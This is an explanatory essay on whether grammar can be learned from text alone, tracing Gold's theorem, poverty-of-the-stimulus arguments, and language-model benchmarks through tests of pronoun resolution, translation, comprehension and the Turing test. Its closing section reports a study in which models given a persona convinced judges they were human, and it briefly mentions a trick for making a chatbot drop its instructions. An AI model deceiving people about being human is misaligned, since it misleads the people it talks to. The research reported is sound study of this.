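Horning's Stanford dissertation, *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969), gave the first important positive result, two years after Gold's paper. As Norvig summarises it, a learner can identify probabilistic context-free grammars from examples alone, to within any chosen margin of error. The result drops two of Gold's conditions. Sentences come at random from a grammar with probabilities attached, rather than in an order designed to mislead, and a close approximation counts as success. In the kind of method involved, as Pereira describes it, each of the infinitely many possible grammars gets a starting probability, which is higher the fewer symbols the grammar takes to write down. The learner then revises these probabilities as sentences arrive.

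Probabilities let a learner draw conclusions from what speakers don't say. Suppose that speakers of the infinite language use at least one *very* in a tenth of their sentences. The chance that a hundred of their sentences contain no *very* is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. A learner who hears a hundred sentences without *very* therefore has good reason to think that the language doesn't allow it, even though nobody has said so.

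Some philosophers had already appealed to this sort of evidence against Gold. Jesse Prinz suggested that children might predict what they will hear next and treat a failed prediction as a sign that a rule was wrong. Johnson replies that Gold's theorem also covers learners who make predictions. He is right under Gold's definitions, because the sequence can leave out a sentence for as long as it takes to mislead the learner. But a sentence's absence is evidence against it only when speakers would have had a steady chance of saying it if it were grammatical, and real speakers come much closer to that condition than to Gold's worst-case sequence.

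Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, extended the positive result far beyond context-free grammars, to text generated by any process that a computer could carry out with coin flips supplying the randomness. Their ideal learner follows a simplicity principle. It weighs together many computer programs that would print the text so far, and gives the shorter ones more influence.

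A small example shows how this corrects a guess that allows too many sentences. Suppose a strict grammar allows eight equally likely sentences, and a loose one allows those eight and eight more. Picking out one sentence takes three binary digits under the strict grammar and four under the loose one, so the loose grammar needs an extra digit for every sentence the learner hears. The strict grammar may need an extra rule that takes, say, fifty more digits to write down. Once the learner has heard more than fifty sentences, the strict grammar gives the shorter total description, and the learner switches to it without anyone pointing out an error.

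Chater and Vitányi build on a theorem that Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978. It concerns the errors in a learner's predictions, meaning the differences between the probabilities it gives for the next symbol and the true ones. The expected total of the squared errors stays finite however long the text runs, so the errors must shrink towards zero. From this they derive that the learner can eventually judge which sentences are grammatical to any desired accuracy, and can produce text that would almost certainly pass for the text it learned from. They point out that predicting well takes more than grammar, because a learner also has to pick up whatever else affects what people say, including facts about the world. Developers also train language models to predict text.

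They say their work shows that the text contains the information needed to learn a grammar in principle, not that a child could extract it. No computer can carry out the ideal learner's calculations exactly. The results also assume that the learner gets as much text as it needs, and the result about grammaticality assumes that the text has no errors.

Pereira raises a similar practical difficulty. Even when the examples contain enough information to determine a grammar with hidden parts, working it out from the words alone usually takes more computation than anyone could perform. He adds that researchers had still made real progress with carefully designed models.

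Chater (2004), in the commentary *What can be learned from positive data?*, argued that if the lack of negative examples made language unlearnable, it would also make anything else people learn from experience unlearnable. Children learn that dropped cups don't fall upwards, for example, without being shown labelled examples of things that never happen.

### The poverty of the stimulus

The argument about children goes by the name of the poverty of the stimulus. Its standard example is the way English speakers form yes/no questions. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?", and a child who hears many such pairs could explain them by either of two rules:

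- Move the first *is* to the front.
- Move the *is* of the main clause to the front.

The two rules give the same result for every simple sentence, but they can give different results when the subject contains a relative clause. From "The dog that is barking is hungry", moving the first *is* gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which no English speaker says. Moving the main *is* gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A child can apply the first rule just by going through the words in order. To apply the second, she has to know that "the dog that is barking" is one phrase and that the *is* inside it belongs to a different clause.

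Chomsky claimed that children rarely or never hear the questions that would decide between the rules, yet they all arrive at the second rule without trying the first. He concluded that they must be born with something that excludes rules based only on word order. He meant this as one example of many.

The deciding sentences may not be missing. Pereira cites the linguist Geoffrey Pullum, who found in 1996 that sentences of this kind occur with significant frequency.

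Ordinary statements can also provide the evidence, not only questions of that exact form. "I fed the dog that is barking" shows that "the dog that is barking" behaves as a unit, since a speaker can replace the whole phrase with *it*. A learner that looks for the shortest description may get a shorter one by treating the phrase as a unit everywhere, including in questions, than by adding a separate rule for questions. Whether it does depends on the details, and Chater and Vitányi leave open how much text a learner needs for any particular construction.

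A program can also get this example right without having found any rule about clauses. The pair "that barking" is rare in English, so a program that only counts neighbouring words may favour the correct question.

Pereira agrees that no learner can generalise from limited examples unless something restricts the hypotheses it considers. He objects mainly to the last step of the argument, because it does not follow that the restriction must be specific to language. Learning theorists measure how hard it is to choose among a set of hypotheses by how many distinctions the hypotheses can draw between examples, whatever the subject. For example, a learner who knows that people above some height count as tall, but not which height, needs only a modest number of examples to come close to the right one, even though there are infinitely many possibilities.

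This bears on Chomsky's later theory that children are born with a finite set of grammatical switches and only have to set them. One switch is supposed to determine whether speakers may drop a pronoun, as Spanish speakers do when they say "Tengo hambre", literally "have hunger". Pereira points out that a finite set of possible grammars is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning. Some infinite sets are learnable, and thirty two-way switches already allow more than a billion combinations, which can be impractical to search.

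### Children and machines

Norvig quotes a further objection from Chomsky, that nobody can seriously propose that a child learns the values of a billion parameters in a childhood of a hundred million seconds, or a little over three years. Norvig replies that nobody proposes that the child learns them one at a time, because smoothing sets many of them at once. In any case, the objection is about children, and a machine can be trained on more text than anyone could hear in a lifetime.

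The form of the poverty of the stimulus argument that depends on what children hear is partly a claim about limited input. The 1957 sentences and Gold's theorem concern learning from any amount of text, and they support the doubt that a machine could learn grammar from any number of examples. The two claims are distinct, but people who argued from the poverty of the stimulus often treated them as one. Chater and Vitányi observe that such arguments typically imply that learning would fail however many correct sentences the learner received.

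The distinction matters because the gap is so large. If sentences average ten words, 4.28 million of them contain about 43 million words. Norvig took the spelling statistics in his essay from a collection of a trillion words, more than twenty thousand times as many. A machine that learned English grammar from a trillion words would refute the claim about machines, but it would be weak evidence about children, since a trillion words may contain thousands of examples of a construction that a child never encounters.

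Training a network on text at the scale of a child's experience is a fairer test of the claim about children, and researchers have since trained networks on both scales. But a network's failure on child-scale text would not show that children have an inborn grammar. As Pereira notes, a child also hears tone of voice and sees what people are talking about, and she may have general learning abilities that the network lacks. Norvig says people undoubtedly have some inborn capacity for learning language, but that nobody knows whether it is specific to language.

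Chomsky did not think that success with machines would settle much. Norvig's essay responded to Chomsky's remarks at a 2011 symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he said that work on statistical models had brought some successes and many failures, and that it counted "approximating unanalyzed data" as success. In his view, linguistics should explain the knowledge in a speaker's head, and a program that predicts text well may have nothing like it. That is a reasonable aim for a science of the mind, but it leaves open whether a machine can acquire grammar from text, which is the question that matters for forecasting AI. The theoretical replies had answered the supposed proofs that a machine could not do this, but had not produced one that did. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) conceded that existing systems were still very far from acquiring a language by mere exposure,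 though they thought the pace of progress suggested that the barriers might be surmountable.

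## Did language models show that grammar can be learned from text alone?

After 2013, neural networks became much better at predicting text, and researchers began to test how much grammar the networks had learned. The early results were poor.

### The keys to the cabinet

English present-tense verbs agree with their subjects, so people write "the key is" but "the keys are". In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun nearest the verb is *cabinet*, and a program that matched each verb to the noun just before it would write *is*. To choose *are*, a program has to connect the verb with *keys*. Linguists call a misleading noun like *cabinet* an attractor.

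Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, took about 1.35 million such cases from Wikipedia and cut each sentence off just before the verb. They used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. An LSTM trained specifically to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural was wrong in 0.83% of the test cases. One trained only to predict the next word, as a language model, gave more probability to the wrong form of the verb in 6.78%.

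An error rate of 6.78% is high given that most sentences are easy. A network that was given only the nouns, and so had very little grammatical information, made only about 4.5% errors. On sentences with one attractor, the language model chose the wrong form 32.6% of the time. A much larger language model from Google, trained on a billion words of text, still got 28.5% wrong. The specifically trained network did far better on hard sentences, with 17.6% errors even when there were four attractors. An LSTM could therefore represent the dependency, but had trouble learning it from prediction alone.

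Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word did not provide enough signal for learning grammar, and that developers who cared about grammar should train for it directly. They thought more text was unlikely to help, since Google's model had already seen several hundred times as much as the model trained directly on grammar. They allowed that stronger kinds of network might reduce the errors. For a few years, their results were reasonable evidence for doubting that grammar could be learned from text alone.

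### One word apart

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) widened the test from one rule of English to 67. It tests each rule with 1,000 generated minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, with one acceptable and the other not, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model scores a point when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. Individual native speakers given the same task chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time, and a majority vote among them did so 96.4% of the time.

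| Model | Training text (tokens) | All pairs | Subject-verb agreement | Islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of five-word strings | 3.1 billion | 61.2% | 60.3% | 57.2% |
| LSTM | 83 million | 69.8% | 80.1% | 46.6% |
| Transformer-XL | 103 million | 69.6% | 76.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-2 | about 8 billion | 81.5% | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| Individual people | | 88.6% | 90.9% | 84.9% |

Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. English allows "Which bikes is John fixing?" but not "Which is John fixing bikes?" GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Transformer-XL are both transformers, networks that can use many earlier tokens directly when they predict the next one. The counting model's low score, despite training on 3.1 billion tokens, suggests that statistics about neighbouring words are not enough to pass this test.

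Since Transformer-XL did no better than the LSTM, Warstadt and colleagues credited GPT-2's lead mainly to its larger training set. They also extended the learning curves of the two smaller models and estimated that those models would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on the hardest rules. GPT-2's results show that this extrapolation was unreliable. On islands, Transformer-XL gained about 0.4 points each time its training text doubled. GPT-2 had about eighty times as much text, or a little over six doublings, which predicts a gain of about 2.5 points. It scored 22 points higher, although its text also came from a wider range of sources.

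GPT-2 had not mastered agreement either. Its accuracy fell 22 points when an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject, came between the subject and the verb. People also make more mistakes with attractors, but a drop that large leaves room to doubt that the model had learned the whole rule.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 with Llama-3-70B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, on BLiMP and other collections of sentence pairs. Both models got about 80% of the pairs right. Llama writes far better English than GPT-2, so the pairs evidently fail to test much of what improved. Some of the errors may come from the test sentences themselves. According to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences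 with little variety of structure.

### What a minimal pair can and cannot measure

A language model gives every string of words some probability, including ungrammatical strings. Hu and colleagues explain why comparing two strings can still reveal something about grammar. In their account, a speaker first has a message *m* in mind and then either puts it into words correctly (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a sentence is a sum over both possibilities for every message:

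P(sentence) = sum over m and g of P(sentence | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The last factor, how often people want to express that message, can outweigh the others, as it did with the sentences about New York and Dayton. If people mention the moon fifty times as often as they mention several moons, and get the verb wrong one time in twenty, the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" will turn up about 2.6 times as often as the grammatical "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" the higher probability. A minimal pair removes this problem by keeping the message nearly constant. "The moons emerge" and "The moons emerges" differ only in the error, so a model that has learned agreement should give the first a higher probability.

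Critics such as Leivada and colleagues, whom Hu and colleagues quote, argue that a speaker can judge a sentence by itself, and that if probability tracked grammar, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. To look for such a threshold, Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from five collections and measured the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence would outscore a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. A chance of 0.5 means no separation. Neither model exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for sentence length and word frequency.

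Chomsky predicted in 1957 that ranking strings by probability would mix grammatical and ungrammatical ones throughout the list, and he was right. But under Hu and colleagues' account, this would happen even if a model had learned the grammar perfectly, because the strings express messages of very different likelihood. The lack of a probability threshold separating grammatical from ungrammatical strings is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks grammar. Asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical is no better a test, since its answer also depends on whether it has learned what *grammatical* means.

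A good score on minimal pairs does not prove that a model has learned a rule, either, as Warstadt and colleagues warned. After *what*, an English verb must lack its object, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find". After *that*, the verb must keep its object. The models in their study mostly gave low probability to sentences with a surplus object after *what*, but failed to do so for sentences with a missing object after *that*. A model with the general rule should pass both tests, so the good score on the first test alone would have been misleading.

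### Training on a child's share of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, to make the test closer to a child's experience. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023), which describes an entry in the first round, attributes these limits to an estimate that children encounter 2 to 7 million words a year.

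*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the leading entries from the first three rounds of the challenge. GPT-BERT, a 2024 entry, had the best BLiMP scores, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. It learns partly by predicting the next word and partly by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. With a small fraction of GPT-2's text, GPT-BERT beat GPT-2's original score and came close to the 88.6% of individual people. An ordinary GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words from the challenge reached only 75%, so the training method matters a good deal.

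*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites the first round's winners, which outscored models trained on trillions of words, as a sign that statistical learners need less text than people had thought. Bazin and colleagues are less impressed because of how the models were trained and tested.

Even with the word limit, models train under conditions unlike a child's. Only about 19% of GPT-BERT's text was transcribed speech, and about 10% was speech of the kind adults address to children. Models also process their text several times. The organisers now allow up to ten passes, so a model with 100 million words can process a billion, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers had defended repetition by saying that people can go back over remembered language, but Bazin and colleagues think this defence needed an argument to support it. *Findings of the Second BabyLM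 Challenge* (2024) also reports a strong correlation between the amount of computation used in training and the score.

Changes that should make a model's experience more like a child's have had little effect. Researchers who presented simple sentences before complex ones got no consistent benefit. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did as well on the BLiMP grammar test as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bazin and colleagues infer that these networks and children learn in different ways.

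BLiMP also leaves out the sentences the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about, such as "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" On a benchmark designed for those cases, GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% overall and barely beat chance on forming questions. Increasing the training text to 50 million words did not help with questions. Another group trained an LSTM and a transformer on 9.6 million words from recorded conversations with children, and neither network followed the clause-based rule that children arrive at.

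This is the hardest evidence to explain for anyone who thinks that general-purpose learning is enough. Chomsky's argument predicts that a learner without inborn grammar would fail on exactly these sentences. But the networks that failed are small and of standard design, and other networks soon surpassed the ones that produced the negative result in 2016. Other child-scale models have done well on difficult patterns. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found that entries from the 2024 round had learned a varied set of constructions, including some that look alike on the surface.

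This work has focused mainly on English, but a theory of inborn grammar has to hold for every language that children learn. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a fourth round of BabyLM with a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

### Languages that nobody could speak

Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a 2023 New York Times essay, that people have a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn. Programs like ChatGPT, they wrote, learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, a program's success with English would not help explain why human languages take the forms they do.

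Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, found that the proponents of this claim had cited only one experiment. In it, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) trained recurrent networks on reversed sentences and other unnatural material, and the networks still did well on subject-verb agreement. Linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, so Kallini and colleagues built a range of languages that they thought nobody would call possible. Each came from applying a rule to every sentence of the BabyLM text. Some of the rules would change "She feeds his very noisy dog." as follows:

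| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| None (English) | She feeds his very noisy dog . |
| Shuffle at random, differently for each sentence | noisy She . his dog very feeds |
| Put every other word first, then the rest | She his noisy . feeds very dog |
| Reverse the sentence | . dog noisy very his feeds She |
| Move the verb's ending four words on | She feed his very noisy dog -s . |

Other versions shuffled each sentence in a fixed way that depended on its length, or shuffled only within windows of three, five or ten tokens. For every language, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 from scratch five times, with different random starting points, and measured its perplexity on new sentences in that language. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens.

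English had lower perplexity than every shuffled language throughout training, and the random shuffle had the highest. When words were shuffled within windows, smaller windows gave lower perplexity. Reversed languages had perplexities much closer to English's, and moving the verb ending made very little difference.

Kallini and colleagues therefore looked more closely at the verb endings. They compared these languages with a control in which the ending is a separate marker straight after the verb. The model predicted the marker best in the control, but it also learned to expect the marker when it came four words later. To trace how information about the subject travelled through the network, the researchers took internal values the network computed for a sentence with a plural subject, inserted them into its processing of the same sentence with a singular subject, and looked at where this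 changed the predicted ending. The information followed the same route in all the languages, but the control model reached nearly perfect accuracy sooner.

GPT-2 had somewhat more difficulty learning the counting rule than the natural one. Kallini and colleagues think the cause may be a bias towards patterns that link nearby words. This bias would come from training on next-word prediction, and people may share it.

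The weak point is that the largest gaps involve the languages with the least structure to learn. No learner could predict the order of a randomly shuffled sentence, so high perplexity on shuffled text is not evidence about the learner. Reversing a sentence loses no information, so an ideal learner that had worked out the rule would predict reversed English as well as ordinary English. A difference between those two would reveal a preference in the network, but the differences found were small.

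*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), a commentary, makes a similar objection. It reviews the literature and concludes that models often learn natural languages and many impossible ones equally well, and that the ones they learn poorly are simply more complex or random. Another rebuttal, by Hunter, is cited in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) and is titled "Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones". Constituents are the phrases that make up a sentence. The control rule puts the marker right after the verb, which a counting rule can also do by counting to zero, so the experiment does not compare counting with phrase structure.

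Researchers also repeated the comparison in other languages. If a model separates possible from impossible languages, it should find natural languages as a group easier than impossible ones. *Anything Goes?* (2025) tested this with several language families and found no such division. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that each natural language grouped with its own scrambled variants, and that models often did better on the variants. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), however, a small GPT-2 did better on natural text, with an average penalty of 0.83, compared with 1.63 with an artificial negation rule and 1.81 on reversed text. That study trained only one model per language, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gap.

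The comparison with people is weaker than either side suggests. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) disputes Kallini and colleagues' ranking of the languages, but also points out that people can learn rules of an "impossible" kind. The human evidence is narrower. It shows that the brain's language networks become progressively less active when people process such structures. Perplexity and brain activity are very different measurements, and it isn't clear that one should predict the other.

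### Is a good predictor a theory of language?

In his 2023 essay *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Steven Piantadosi argued that the models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". The models learn grammatical English from text, which many linguists had thought impossible.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that children become fluent with several orders of magnitude less language than these models need, and that how they do so is the puzzle Chomsky originally raised. They say that language models teach us roughly as much about the human mind as aeroplanes teach us about birds. They also argue that a scientific theory has to give an explanation people can interpret, which a network's predictions do not. Roni Katzir objects that the difference between an unlikely sentence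 and an ungrammatical one is "entirely foreign" to a language model.

The first of these objections is about evidence, and a model that learned the way children do, from as little language, would answer it. The demand for explanation would remain. A network that matched a five-year-old on every test would show that no grammar had to be built in, but linguists might still be unable to say what the child knows.

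In *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling* (2025), which closes a journal issue on Piantadosi's essay, Chesi agrees with most of the replies that language models do not refute Chomsky's programme. But he thinks critics often attack the wrong thing. In his view, a trained model corresponds to an adult's grammar, while the network's design before training corresponds to what a child brings to learning a language. A network design can therefore express a theory of what is inborn. On that reading, the BabyLM results test that theory, and the standard transformer does not yet do well enough to pass.

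Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argue in their 2025 article, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, that the models can teach linguists something but do not make linguistic theory unnecessary. They also co-wrote Kallini's paper, which uses a model as a nonhuman language learner to compare with humans. This is probably the most useful way to use a model, although it depends on the disputed claim that models and infants find the same languages easier to learn.

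### Machines with plenty of text, and children without it

The doubt that machines could learn grammar from text was wrong. Nobody gave GPT-2 a grammar, yet in 2019 it came within two points of individual people on subject-verb agreement. Earlier language models had failed badly on the harder cases. Later models write long passages with few grammatical errors. A transformer's design favours some patterns over others, but that bias is not knowledge of language. Katzir's objection concerns what a model's probabilities represent, and a model can write grammatical passages whatever they represent. It is less certain how far the models have acquired the exact rules that linguists describe, especially for rare constructions, where they score lowest.

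Chomsky's distinction between probability and grammaticality has held up, but the inference that a probabilistic learner cannot acquire grammar has not.

It is still unclear whether children could learn grammar from what they hear alone. No network trained only on the kind and amount of language children hear has yet matched them on the disputed constructions. Inborn grammar would explain the gap, but so would the richer surroundings and general learning abilities that Pereira mentioned, and the experiments so far cannot distinguish these explanations. A network that learned to form questions correctly from one pass through a few tens of millions of words of everyday speech would show that such a learner needs no built-in grammar, though children might still have one.

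Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull claimed that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. That is false as stated, because models learn some artificial languages less readily than English. Comparisons across languages have supported a weaker claim, that models do not separate the two kinds where humans do.

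## How well do language models do on the tasks that were called AI-complete?

People who called language AI-complete pointed to tasks that seemed to need more than fluency: resolving ambiguous pronouns, translating as well as a professional, answering questions about a text, and holding a conversation. Researchers have now tested language models on all of these, and on the newer task of working out the rules of a language the model has had little exposure to.

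### Winograd schemas

In the 2016 contest, no program did much better than chance on Winograd schemas, paired sentences in which a word or two decides what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces later work on the test, which Davis and his co-author Morgenstern had helped create. Most researchers reported scores on 273 sentences that Davis and others had written and posted on the web.

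| Year | Program | Extra practice on similar questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | An LSTM built for the task | No | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT | Yes | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% |

RoBERTa is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In November 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues brought it close to human performance on the Winograd Schema Challenge by training it further on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar sentences that they had paid online workers to write. GPT-3 came within two points of RoBERTa's score without that training. People scored 92.1% on 143 of the original items, but another study, which did not describe its method, put them at only 86.5% on the full set. The models were therefore either just short of people or level with them.

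Some of the items can be answered by word association. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or, in the other version, removed. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a program can infer from the word *repaired* that "it" is the roof. Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such items among the 273, or 13.6%. That is too few to explain the scores. A program that got all 37 by association and guessed at random on the rest would score about 57%. Even if RoBERTa got all 37 that way, it still got about 89% of the others right.

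Leakage from training text is harder to measure. The Winograd schema sentences had been on the web since about 2011, and the one about the trophy and the suitcase has appeared in hundreds of articles, so a model trained on web text may have seen the questions and their answers. Elazar and colleagues (2021) blamed inflated scores on this leakage, leftover clues in the sentences and lenient scoring. Scoring each sentence separately is lenient because a program that gets 90% of sentences right may get both halves right in only 80% of pairs. Scores fell significantly when the researchers corrected for these problems. But they focused on models trained on labelled examples, so their results don't settle how much of GPT-3's score came from memory.

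WinoGrande was supposed to be harder to game because its designers filtered out items that simple classifiers found easy. By 2021 a program had scored 91.3% on it, compared with 94% for people. Some poor questions got through the filter, including one that says a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths and asks whether this is because the tables or the tablecloths "were square".

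Models could also choose the right noun without recognizing why it was right. Researchers wrote correct and incorrect explanations for the answers and asked models to pick between them. In 2022, models that had answered correctly still often picked the wrong explanation. The schemas also cover a narrow range. Only one deals with what people think about other people's beliefs, and none has a pronoun whose referent the text never names, as in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home".

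Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without bringing progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues concede that he was right. They judge that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, as they had intended, but did not adequately measure common sense.

### Translation

Translation can pose the same puzzle, as Winograd noticed with the French words for "they". To put "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made" into German, a translator must choose between *sie*, for the shovel, and *er*, for the rake. In 2021, Emelin and Sennrich found that translation programs handled such sentences badly.

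Large language models have since taken over much of machine translation. The field's main yearly comparison is WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers collect fresh texts and have bilingual raters score translations by programs and by people. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems across 30 language pairs, with human raters for half of the pairs. For most pairs, a rater marked each error in a passage as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. To make the test hard, the organisers used a program that predicts translation difficulty to pick the hardest news articles, speech transcripts and social media posts. They then had raters score the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

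Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. The top group consisted of the best translations that a statistical test could not reliably rank against each other. In the other nine pairs, raters preferred at least one program to the human translators by a significant margin. The strongest system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model. The best system's average score was 94.5 from English into Bhojpuri, 91.4 into Japanese, 90.1 into Czech and 82.1 into Italian, but these scores are not directly comparable because different raters scored each language.

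These results need some discounting. The systems were compared with whichever translators produced the reference versions, who may not have been the best available. The raters were professional translators for some language pairs and students, researchers or paid online workers for others, and they often disagreed. The correlation between their scores, which would be 1 if the scores rose and fell together perfectly, was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but 0.23 for Chinese. Quality was also uneven despite the high averages. For most passages at least one system produced a translation that scored 90 or more, but even the best single system often scored below that. Someone who relied on one program with nobody checking, as Bar-Hillel had in mind, would still get many flawed passages.

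The clearest failure was in translation into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, where the best system averaged 11.5 out of 100. A shortage of text does not always lead to such a poor result, since systems did better on Bhojpuri, which the organisers also counted among the languages with the fewest resources. Some weaker systems copied the English instead of translating it, or wrote Hindi when asked for Marathi. Speech was the hardest material for most languages, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained errors. In separate tests, even the leading systems had trouble with non-standard spelling and usage, specialist terms and grammatical gender in particular language pairs.

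Long documents did not show up as a weakness. The longest texts, chapters of fiction of roughly 5,000 words each for English, got the highest scores in 11 of the 12 language pairs with English originals and a 0-to-100 rating. This surprised Kocmi and colleagues, who suggested that there was too little fiction to select the hardest texts, and that raters who look for errors may give full marks to a translation that is correct but has lost the author's voice. In the two pairs that used a different scoring method, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, raters saw pieces of at most twelve sentences, so they would miss a mistake that only shows across chapters.

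*WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026), which announces the next round, adds three small European languages, Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, and instructions on how to translate each text. The 2025 results are also a reason for caution about automatic scores. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on these scores in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower than the best systems. Some entrants had trained their systems on one of the scoring tools.

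### Questions about short texts

A more direct way to test understanding is to tell a reader something simple and then ask about it. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) asked seven models 40 such questions. In one, the text is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. All the questions used common verbs and proper names, and none used pronouns or negation. The researchers asked each model every question three times, then three more times with an instruction to answer in one word. They also asked 400 native English speakers the same questions.

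Overall, the models did no better than chance. ChatGPT-4 got 83% right, Falcon and Llama 2 each got 66%, and Google's Bard did worse than chance. The researchers' statistical analysis implies that a typical person would answer a typical question correctly about 96% of the time. A typical model would do so about 44% of the time when it could answer at any length, and about 69% when it had to use one word. The models did worse with longer answers partly because they contradicted themselves. When Google's Gemini was told that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, and was asked whether Franck was read to, it replied that it needed more information, such as what John was reading.

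People almost never changed their answer when a question was repeated, but the models often did. Bard gave the same answer all three times on 66% of items, and Falcon, the most consistent model, did so on 83%.

Dentella and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with the 51 people who made no mistakes, and concluded that the best model was worse than the best humans. That comparison is lopsided, because a person needed 60 correct answers for a perfect score and the model needed 240. A comparison with the typical person is fairer and still leaves a gap of about 13 points. Some of the expected answers also depend on convention. After "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", the expected answer to whether Molly was kissed is no, but strictly the text leaves that open, and the researchers note that some people think of a kiss as mutual. This probably didn't lower the models' scores much, because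 long answers were marked leniently, and one that avoided a clear error without committing itself counted as correct.

The larger limitation is that the researchers ran the tests between December 2023 and February 2024, so the scores describe models several generations older than those that took part in the linguistics contest described below.

### The Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 version of the test, the judge questions a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick out the person. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell them apart. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such games, each lasting at most five minutes, with undergraduates and people recruited online. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received instructions to play a shy young person who knows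 internet culture and uses slang.

The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the program as the human.

| Program | Undergraduates | Online recruits | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

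A judge guessing at random would pick the program half the time. Judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so they chose it as the human more often than they chose the actual person. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules, to check that the judges were not guessing at random. They were not, but they still chose ELIZA over the person in almost a quarter of its games. GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

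The results therefore depended heavily on the persona and on what judges talked about. The typical game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing mistake or a casual phrase. The judges who did best said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a known trick for making a chatbot drop its instructions. Showing too much knowledge could count against a witness, so a model had to leave much of its knowledge out of its answers.

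Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely in *A Rigorous Turing Test* and got nearly the opposite result. Only one participant mistook the language model for the human, and the researchers say it is premature to claim that a model has passed the test. They appear to have tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the disagreement could come from the rules, the model or the prompt.

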